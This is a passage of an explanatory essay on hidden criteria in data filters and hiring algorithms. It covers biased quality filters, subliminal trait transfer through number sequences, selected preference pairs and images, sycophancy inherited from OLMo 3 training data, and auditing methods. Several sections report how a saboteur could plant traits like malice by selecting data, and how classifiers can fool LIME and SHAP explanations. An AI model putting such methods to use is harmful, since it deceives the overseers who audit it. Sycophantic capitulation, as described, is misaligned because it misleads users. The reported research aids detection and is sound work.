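Together, these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter could have a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the gap between urban and rural schools may come from what the students wrote about rather than how they wrote.

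The filter's scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on the essay question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience, scored far lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

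The researchers did not train a language model on the articles that scored well, so their results show whose writing the filter would exclude, but not how excluding it would change the model. They recommend that developers document their criteria and examine what those criteria exclude, since every selection favours some kind of language and the right choice depends on what the model is for.

### What more recent filters keep and remove

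Different filters can be biased in opposite directions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to pages from a 2024 Common Crawl archive and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. Two of the filters used lists of offensive words, three were classifiers for toxic language, and two were quality filters like GPT-3's.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
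|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-established word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

"Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain ethnic minorities in the West. The filters aimed at harmful language mostly removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. The word list contains terms such as "sex" and "porn", and pornographic actor was the occupation that it and similar filters removed most often among Western women. The quality filters removed more mentions of men. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based one removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. These figures describe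 the people a text mentions, who may be very different from the people who wrote it.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, estimated the share of African American English in 12 collections of training text. In most of them, it was between 0.01% and 0.2% of documents. They then ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that a dialect classifier had labelled as African American English or as the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the pages in African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so filters that favour encyclopaedic writing do not always disadvantage the dialect.

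The dialect classifier makes this result less certain. The filter test counted a text as African American English if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 80%. When three native speakers checked texts from another collection, C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of those that met this threshold. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so a filter that removed such lists would appear to be removing African American English.

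A comparison of two versions of C4 raises the same problem. The original version excludes every page that contains a word from a block list. By the published counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American English. It removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, but they judged that about half of the remaining texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Some were advertisements from companies imitating the dialect. A model trained on this version therefore learns from little text in the dialect, and much of that text is imitation.

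Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on transcripts of conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations, the closest of these to everyday speech. But few such transcripts exist online, so a less strict filter alone would not supply them. A developer who wants a model to understand the dialect would have to look for better sources, preferably with the help of people who speak it.

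### Preferences carried by numbers

Anyone who compares the pages a quality filter kept with those it removed can find its criteria. Models can also transmit traits through data that contain no visible sign of those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 and call subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loves cats. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of these sequences (fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples). The student never sees the instruction about cats,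 but when asked for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" much more often than before.

### Selecting examples by a log-likelihood contrast

In subliminal learning the teacher writes the data, while a filter only chooses among existing examples. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that choosing examples can be enough to pass a trait to a model trained on them. The study used preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Developers often train on such data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

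The researchers first write an instruction s that describes a trait, such as always answering in Spanish. For each answer, they calculate how much the instruction changes the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it:

Δ(r) = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

The score of a pair is

Δ(r⁺) − Δ(r⁻)

If the instruction makes the preferred answer 2% more probable and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the pair scores about 0.02. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the instruction. In the Spanish example, the student answered in Spanish even though the original data contained no Spanish.

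Their explanation rests on an approximation:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Here ψ is a list of numbers that depends only on the prompt and answer, and φ is a list that depends only on the instruction. If this holds, every example points slightly towards or away from every trait, even traits unrelated to its content.

Suppose each example moves a model one tiny step, at random, towards a trait or away from it. After 25,000 random examples, most steps have cancelled out, and the model is typically within about 160 steps of where it began. If someone picks 25,000 examples that all point towards the trait, the model moves 25,000 steps. A reader who checked the examples one by one would find nothing, because each still moves the model only one tiny step.

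*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same selected subset affects models with different architectures. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, confirmed this with 25,000 pairs selected from a collection of 740,000. A small model scored the pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for malice, and the selected pairs strengthened the trait in that model and in four unrelated ones. In both studies the researchers had to choose a trait and search for it, so the results are good evidence of what a saboteur could do but weaker evidence that ordinary selection has such effects by accident.

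### Labels from a biased judge

Developers increasingly have a language model judge which of two answers is better and use its verdicts as labels. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels can carry a preference. A neutral student model wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A copy of the same model, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. For each sequence, the researchers labelled the continuation whose log-probability the instruction raised most as preferred and the one it raised least as rejected. They used DPO to train one student on these labels and another on the labels reversed.

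When the judge preferred lions, the first student gave "lion" a higher probability than the second on 96% of the test questions. The figure was 82% for cats but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance. A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect with ordinary fine-tuning but weakened it with DPO.

In this experiment the researchers calculated the labels from the judge's internal probabilities, not from stated verdicts, using almost the same contrast as Aden-Ali and colleagues. When they instead asked the judge to choose between two continuations, as developers normally do, the figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the preference moved in the wrong direction. A judge that had been through subliminal learning transmitted some preference for lions and pandas, but none for cats. The study shows that labels can carry a hidden preference, but provides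 little evidence that a judge's ordinary verdicts do so reliably.

### Choosing among near-identical images

Developers who collect images often find several copies of the same picture and keep only one. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the seemingly unimportant choice of which copy to keep can transmit a preference.

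Researchers took 8,000 photographs with human-written captions and made eight versions of each, varying the compression and slightly changing the cropping, brightness and colour. To select among these versions, they fine-tuned four copies of a model, called curators, to name the owl when asked to choose among eight animals. For each photograph, these curators selected the version that made the existing caption most probable. Neutral curators, trained to name all eight animals equally often, made their own selections. The researchers then trained new student models to caption the selected images and asked them, without showing any images, which of the eight animals they preferred.

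| Model | Owl answers, neutral curators | Owl answers, owl-loving curators | Rise in the owl's relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 28.6% | 39.1% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.3% | 7.6% | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 39% |

The last column, converted from the published logarithms, compares the owl's probability with the average for the other seven animals. It shows an effect in all four models, but the effect changed many answers only in Qwen3-VL. In the other three, the owl gained between two and five answers out of 384.

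The effect is unlikely to be an accident of training. When the researchers replaced the curators' choices with random ones, changing the same number of images, the model trained on the owl-loving curators' choices scored higher than one trained on the random choices in 235 of 240 comparisons. The researchers could not identify which image features carried the preference. Matching the amount of compression did not reproduce the effect in the two Qwen models, so compression alone does not explain it.

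Some of the students also passed the preference on. Kim and colleagues had them write captions for new images, removed any captions that mentioned owls, and trained another generation on the rest. In Qwen3-VL, owl answers rose by 7 points. This resembles the feedback loops in lending and policing, except that each generation here is a new model.

These findings have considerable limits. The curators' preference was artificially strong, and transfer was much weaker when the owl was the answer in only half of their training examples. Students did not consistently name owls more often when they could name any animal rather than choose from a list. None of the four attempts to pass the preference to a student that started from a different model met the researchers' criterion for success. The effect shrank with more photographs and the same amount of training, and nobody has tested it at the scale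 of a commercial system.

### Whether the fine-tuning method creates the effect

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper, published in June 2026, states their view that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a model's large tables of weights directly, LoRA leaves each table W₀ as it is and adds a correction made from two much smaller ones:

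W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while adjusting all the weights directly produced no effect. They propose that a student could learn just which digits the teacher favors, but at some ranks it finds a solution in which those digits are entangled with the animal.

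The inherited trait also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student trained and questioned with the model's standard system prompt named the wolf about 50% of the time, compared with 9% before training. Without that prompt, the same student named it 13% of the time. Most of the effect came from what the correction did at the word "Qwen", the model's name, in the standard prompt. An organisation could therefore miss an inherited trait if it tests a model with a different prompt from the one used in deployment.

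A reply appeared in July. According to Kim and colleagues, Lawrence Feng reported on the forum LessWrong that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank, and also without LoRA, given enough data and an adjusted learning rate (the size of each training step). Kim and colleagues also observed transfer in LLaVA when they trained all the weights of its language model. These results are evidence against the claim that LoRA creates the effect, but they are consistent with Nief and colleagues' view that it depends heavily on the training settings.

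Hu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the findings, having recovered the teacher's trait from number sequences even when students trained on them had not acquired it. They then changed how the students were trained, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens (words or fragments of words) to the system prompt or by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each change produced the effect in Llama models that had previously shown almost none. On this account, the data contain the trait either way, and the training method determines whether a student picks it up. A developer who tests a dataset on one model and finds no change therefore can't assume the dataset is safe for another.

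### A trait that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers gave the teacher, judge or curator its preference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a comparable effect in data from the actual development of OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer. It switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before training on preference data and in 32% afterwards.

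The data contained no examples of such behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one exchange, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations in the whole set. In those, the user typically asked the model to update missing facts, and the model did so in both the preferred and the rejected answer.

The cause seems to be which model wrote each answer. For about half of the data, OLMo's developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected answer. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on this half alone, its rate of giving in was 35%, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels.

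They also trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so this correlation can't fully separate inherited sycophancy from other effects of imitating a more capable model. The student model came from a different family than Qwen, so the effect did not require a shared starting model here.

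In the other main part of the data, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on this part alone produced less than half of the increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that a judge looking for quality tends to pick answers from capable models, which are often sycophantic too. Selecting for quality then also selects for sycophancy, as selecting for the club also selected for members of group A in the earlier example. Using many models reduces the sycophancy in the data because few of the chosen answers come from the most sycophantic model.

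Removing the worst training examples had only a weak effect on sycophancy, even when the researchers removed as many as 60,000, apparently because nearly every training pair contributed a little. They identified the examples with a method that traces behaviour back to particular training data and had reduced other unwanted traits. Testing the models that write or select the data is more promising, since how often they give in roughly predicts how often the student will. But developers can only test for traits they have thought of.

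### Recovering a hidden trait in words

Reading the data cannot replace such tests. Kim and colleagues note that in Cloud's experiments, a language model asked to identify the teacher's trait from number sequences did little better than chance. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues tried another approach, SALVE, which searches for the instruction that would make a dataset most probable.

If a teacher wrote the answers under an instruction s*, the average loss of a candidate instruction s, measured as the negative log-probability of the answers, is

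loss(s) = H + D(s*, s)

H is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which no instruction can remove. D measures how differently the model answers under s and s*, and is zero if there is no difference. The loss is therefore lowest for the original instruction, so someone who could try every possible text would find it.

There are too many possible system prompts to try them all, so SALVE first replaces the words of a system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them to make the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to write out its system prompt. The model generates candidate sentences, and over 12 rounds the search keeps those that lower the loss most and extends them.

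In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the text SALVE produced named the right animal. On average, the text closed about three-quarters of the gap in loss between an empty prompt and the original instruction. An earlier method that also asks the model to put tuned vectors into words succeeded in 17 runs, while seven methods that search for the words directly never named the animal. SALVE also worked on the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or malice. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts produced a text from which another language model could usually identify the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost never produced such a text.

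The texts need careful reading. One that revealed sycophancy also contained a warning about being judgmental about carbohydrates, which had nothing to do with the data. A single prompt may also capture a dataset's most prominent trait but miss weaker ones. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that researchers had built to carry a trait. They cite the sycophancy in OLMo 3's data as a case outside the laboratory and propose extending their method to such cases, where there is no original instruction to recover.

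## Why the learned criteria go unnoticed

A preference hidden in number sequences is hard to find even when someone is looking for it. A simple comparison of the right cases would reveal most hidden criteria, but organisations can use a filter for years without making one. St George's relied on its program for about four years, although anyone with access could have read the penalties. A learned filter may have no penalty to read, and the usual tests, explanations and human checks can also miss the hidden criterion.

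### Agreement with past decisions as a test

Developers normally test a filter on historical data that they held back from training. If the labels are past hiring decisions, the filter learns any bias in them, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) warn in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. The held-back decisions contain the same bias, so a filter that has learned it scores better on the test.

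Suppose a panel judged 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and half of each group were qualified. The panel accepted all the qualified applicants from A but only 200 of the 250 qualified applicants from B, rejecting the other 50 because of the school they had attended. One filter accepts everyone who is qualified, while another has also learned to reject people from that school.

| | Accepts everyone qualified | Copies the panel |
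|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 95% | 100% |
| Accepted among the panel's rejects, group A | 0% | 0% |
| Accepted among the panel's rejects, group B | 17% | 0% |

The test counts the 50 good decisions as errors. A check for discrimination can go wrong in the same way. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes equalized odds, a common standard that requires a filter to have the same error rates in every group. When errors are measured against the panel's verdicts, the filter that copies the panel meets this standard perfectly, while the fair filter fails it and appears to favour group B.

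The problem extends beyond prejudice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink did predict the label. Held-back images from the same source have the same marks, so finding the ink raises the classifier's test score. The fault appears only when a clinic uses the classifier on patients whom no doctor has yet examined.

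A test can reveal a hidden criterion learned from historical data only if the test's labels or cases come from another source, as the original scores did in Isley and colleagues' experiment.

### A bias that no rule states

In *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a system can act on a stereotype without representing it anywhere. Her example is a program that predicts from people's ages whether they are good with computers. It uses the nearest-neighbour method, which stores past cases without deriving a rule from them. To classify a new person, the program finds the five people in its records who are closest in age and assigns the label that most of them have.

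If most of the older people in the records have the label "bad with computers", the program will give a new 70-year-old the same label. Its code contains a distance calculation and a vote, but no statement about older people. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

Reading the code also doesn't show where the bias came from. In three of Johnson's scenarios, the program is the same but the bias has a different source. In one, the programmer collected the data at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted-living home to use social media. In another, the person who labelled the cases was prejudiced. In the third, the sample and labels were accurate, and older people in that society were less used to computers.

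In another version, Johnson replaces age with a proxy, trust in Fox News. The American channel's viewers had a median age of 65, so the program still tends to mark down older people.

One objection is that the program does contain the stereotype, in another form. The stored cases are part of the system, and anyone who plots them by age will see the pattern. An investigator could also run the program for every age from 18 to 90 and record the results. If the answer changed at 58, it would be accurate to say that the program treats people of 58 and over as bad with computers.

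This objection is right about the example, and it shows that "nowhere represented" is too strong if it means that nobody could recover the rule. But a weaker version of Johnson's argument still holds, and it matters more in practice. Nobody can find the bias by searching for a line that states it, or remove it by deleting that line. She suggests changing the cases instead, for instance by adding older people who are good with computers.

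Running every possible case also quickly becomes infeasible. Testing every age from 18 to 90 takes 73 runs, but 20 yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and the number of possible résumés has no practical limit. Investigators have to choose which cases to try, and they usually base the choice on what they already suspect.

### Equally accurate filters that treat people differently

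Even a developer who fully understood one trained filter might not know what the next one would do. Training usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so running the same program twice on the same data can produce two different filters. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many filters that do equally well on data held back from training. These filters may behave very differently on other cases.

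The researchers tested this with BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights. They trained it from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Across all 100 models, the correlation between the model's scores and human judgements ranged from 0.87 to 0.90.

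The researchers then measured how each model associated professions with women or men. For doctors, they calculated

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

The difference should average zero for a model without a gender association. The researchers compared it, across many professions, with the actual percentage of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

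A model's accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly it relied on these associations. A developer who picks the most accurate of the 100 models is therefore choosing the strength of the stereotype almost at random. BERT is tiny by current standards, and hardly anyone can afford to train a leading model five times, so it is uncertain how much today's largest models would vary.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how the choice of model can change predictions for individuals. Using the COMPAS data published by ProPublica, they found the most accurate linear classifier and then searched for others that were nearly as accurate. One that was only 1% less accurate gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of the people. For 44% of them, the prediction depended on which of the competing models was chosen.

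A simple argument shows how this is possible. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them must be wrong. If the best model has an error rate of R and its rival's is at most ε higher, then

share of people on whom they disagree ≤ 2R + ε

Two filters that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases, or on none if they make the same mistakes.

Marx and colleagues deliberately looked for the competing models that disagreed most, while Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, examined the models that ordinary retraining produces. For each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer. All but two of these 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. The models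 they had tuned in advance were no better than the rest.

The share of cases on which the 50 models disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood-cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. A case counted even if only one model differed from the rest, so many of these patients would have received the same diagnosis from nearly every model, but for the others the diagnosis depended on the random seed.

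Similarly accurate models can also disagree less often. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a risk-assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained simple scoring models on records of about 17,500 releases and found that those with similar accuracy agreed substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. They had required every model to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and raise it for adverse factors, which probably limited how much the models could differ. When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the prisoner the lowest risk level that any of them assigns.

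Choosing at random among models is not necessarily harmful. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that some arbitrariness may be acceptable in hiring, and may even be needed to stop every employer from rejecting the same people. Arbitrariness is worse in decisions such as prison sentencing, where people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites findings that models' predictions vary most for people near the cut-off and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

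### Explanations that name the wrong feature

An organisation that can't tell how its filter makes decisions may use software to explain it. Feature-importance methods, such as the one Keir and colleagues used on their admissions model, can leave a criterion hidden even when their estimates are correct.

Club members in the earlier example received an 18-point bonus. The records might have nine columns that nearly always agree with membership, such as a newsletter subscription and a parking permit. If training spreads the bonus evenly over these columns, each contributes 2 points, and a chart of the most important features may include none of them.

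Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when several features are closely correlated, a model may keep only some of them. Its choice doesn't show which one affects the outcome. If training puts all the weight on one feature, a feature-importance chart will show only that feature as important, even though any of the others would have worked as well.

Two models can also reach the same results in different ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every case in the data, although one was influenced by gender and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An investigator could tell them apart only by examining the models themselves or testing them on new cases with unusual combinations of traits, such as a woman with the financial history typical of a man.

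A dishonest developer can hide a model's bias from some explanation methods. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, change the features of a case in many ways and measure how the output changes. Many of the altered cases have combinations of features that no real applicant would have. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that first checked whether a case looked real. The classifiers then used a protected attribute such as race to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide artificial ones, so the explanations could point to the harmless feature.

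This shows that such deception is possible, but it does not show that any company practises it. Honest explanations have a related weakness, because they also depend partly on how the filter handles cases that never occur in use.

Marx and colleagues note that two equally accurate lending models may give a rejected applicant contradictory explanations. *Systemizing Multiplicity* adds that advice on how to get a better result may stop being valid when the lender updates its model. An applicant who spends a year paying off a credit card, as the old model's explanation suggested, may find that the new model gives more weight to something else. Language models can write out reasons for their decisions, but they often omit important ones.

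### Reviewers who follow biased recommendations

Many organisations rely on a person to catch what tests and explanations miss. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, and tests how well human review works when the recommendations are biased.

In one experiment, 528 people recruited online chose candidates for 16 kinds of job. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

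Participants worked without recommendations in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had built with different degrees of racial preference. The moderate versions either approximated the preferences of real language models or reversed them. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who favoured white candidates |
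|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and they resisted only slightly when it was total. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices under some conditions. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

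HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes Wilson as saying that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious". A moderate bias is hard to notice because a reviewer sees only a few shortlists at a time. If three out of four shortlists favour white candidates, the reviewer has little reason for suspicion, because a fair system that favoured each group half the time would still produce three or more such lists in 31% of sets of four.

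The experiment probably overstates how far professionals would follow a system's recommendations. The participants had little time and nothing at stake, and because the candidates were equally good, following them never meant choosing a worse candidate. The experiment is strong evidence that people use biased advice to break ties, but weaker evidence that they would accept it against their own judgement.

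In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with a selective American university during a real admissions cycle. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different historical data and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models placed more than 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two rankings differed substantially.

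The officers read essays and recommendation letters and used the score as one input among many, with no cut-off. That probably protected applicants from the arbitrary differences between the models. The experiment can't show whether the officers would correct a bias that both models had learned from the university's past decisions, because both scores would then be skewed in the same direction. The officers might also share that bias.

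In other field studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues, human review reduced bias in some cases and added to it in others. Child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, referred Black and white children for investigation at rates that differed by 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The doctors in Obermeyer's study made little difference to the bias. Human review can therefore reduce a bias, pass it on or add another, and an organisation can't assume that it helps without checking the final decisions.

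### What vendors, buyers and users each see

Even an attentive person usually sees only part of the system. A vendor knows how it trained the filter but may not learn what happens to the people its customers reject. An employer that buys the filter sees the scores and its own hires, but often can't see the training data or the model. The recruiter sees a shortlist, and the applicant sees a single rejection. Johnson notes that companies keep details of their training data and models secret to protect their commercial advantage or their clients' security.

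A buyer may therefore have to rely on the vendor's assurances. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites Drage and Mackereth's argument that vendors who claim to remove race and gender from their systems misunderstand what that would involve. A vendor may sincerely report that it has deleted the race and gender columns, and the buyer may conclude that the filter can't discriminate.

No single employer can see some patterns, because they appear only across employers. Suppose ten firms each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all ten. If the firms all use the same filter with the same cut-off, half of those people will be rejected by all ten. Each firm sees a 50% rejection rate in both cases.

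*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found a pattern of this kind in data from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring assessments. People who applied for 2 to 13 positions were considerably more likely to get the same result every time than under the study's baseline. Some of this may be justified, since a strong candidate should do well in more than one place. But an employer looking only at its own applicants couldn't have seen the pattern.

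### Whether a filter is easier to inspect than a person

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. They accept that reading a learned filter's code won't reveal what it will do, but point out that an investigator can run it, which is impossible with a human mind. A hiring manager who rejected a woman may lie about whether a man with the same résumé would have got an interview, or may not know. An investigator can run the filter on both versions of the résumé and on a million others.

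The choices behind a filter are also more explicit than those behind a person's judgement, because somebody has to specify the outcome it predicts, the features it may use and the cases it learns from. If a firm trained its filter to predict punctuality, a court can ask why and compare the answer with what the firm has rewarded in years of performance reviews and promotions, but nobody can question a manager's intuition in this way.

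The comparison with people is fair, and a good reply to anyone who treats human judgement as the transparent alternative. But the argument depends on access to the program, as Kleinberg and colleagues say, and at St George's, Collier got that access only by chance. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store the training data and all other components of a filter, and make them available for examination.

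They write that once a firm has chosen the outcome, the features, the data and the training procedure, the filter "has essentially been determined", but D'Amour and colleagues' 100 models show that the same choices can produce substantially different filters. An investigator therefore needs the exact filter that made the decisions, since a new one built from the same data and instructions may treat people differently.

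This also weakens one of their proposed checks. To catch a firm that has secretly tampered with the training, they suggest that outsiders train their own filter on the same data and see whether it predicts significantly better. A firm could pass this check by training 100 filters and using the most biased of those that are equally accurate. Singh and Castillo instead used the choice among similarly accurate models to reduce bias. They searched for models with smaller differences in error rates between groups, and found some that were both fairer and more accurate than the one in use.

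Even an investigator with full access can't tell from the records alone how prejudiced a firm's past decisions were, and can test only the properties that someone thinks of.

The argument applies least to search engines and advertising platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues exclude systems that retrain continuously, because their operators may not store enough information to reconstruct how the system worked at a given moment. Someone investigating why an advert reached mostly men last March might be unable to rerun the system that placed it. Hiring filters change more slowly, and the obstacle to examining them is more often legal than technical. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) observed in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws required audits of such systems. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without proper safeguards, discrimination could become even harder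 to detect than when people decide alone.

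## How hidden criteria are found

An investigator's choice of method depends mainly on what they can access. Anyone with a list of past decisions can compare outcomes across groups. Testing how one detail affects the output requires submitting new cases to the filter, and some methods require access to the model itself.

### Comparing groups

Investigators usually start by comparing how often members of different groups pass. They need a record of the decisions and of each person's group, but not access to the filter. American investigators often apply the four-fifths rule, under which a group's pass rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the filter fails the test.

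The rule is easy to satisfy when nearly everyone passes. A filter that rejects 2% of men and 10% of women rejects women five times as often, yet women's pass rate is still 92% of men's.

Pass rates also don't show whether the groups were equally qualified. An investigator can account for this by comparing error rates, such as the share of qualified people in each group whom the filter rejects, but only with a reliable record of who was qualified. Past decisions may contain the bias being investigated, and outcomes are usually known only for people who passed.

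Comparing groups can reveal that a filter is more unequal than the data it learned from. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained one filter on the Adult census data and another on COMPAS records, with protected attributes among the features. In the census records, women had high incomes 36% as often as men, but the filter predicted high incomes for women only 8% as often as for men. The ratio of non-white to white people's high-income rates fell from 0.60 in the records to 0.39 in the predictions. In COMPAS, the ratio of Black to white defendants' rates of favourable results fell from 0.78 to 0.65. The cut-offs probably widened these gaps, as in the club example, but the ratios alone don't show which features were responsible.

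### What 1,000 pairs can show

A paired test needs a way to submit cases, which outsiders sometimes have. For example, anyone with a web browser could have tested whether Google showed different adverts for different names. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount a 2013 finding that searches for African-American-sounding names brought up adverts hinting at an arrest record more often than searches for white-sounding names did.

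Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 applications and submits each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| | Woman's version passes | Woman's version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version passes | 420 | 50 |
| Man's version fails | 30 | 500 |

The filter passes 47% of the men's versions and 45% of the women's, so it easily meets the four-fifths rule. But the 80 reversals split 50 to 30 in favour of men. If the name favoured neither sex, each reversal would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the filter favours men, by between 0.3 and 3.7 percentage points.

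If the reversals had split 40 to 40, the average gap would be zero, but the name would still have changed 80 results. This count assumes that the filter always produces the same result for the same application. Language models often don't, so the auditor should also submit pairs of identical applications. If 60 of 1,000 identical pairs also reverse, most of the 80 reversals are noise.

A result with no reversals shows only, with 95% confidence, that the name affects fewer than 0.3% of verdicts on applications like those in the test. In a million such applications, the name could still change the verdict for almost 3,000 people.

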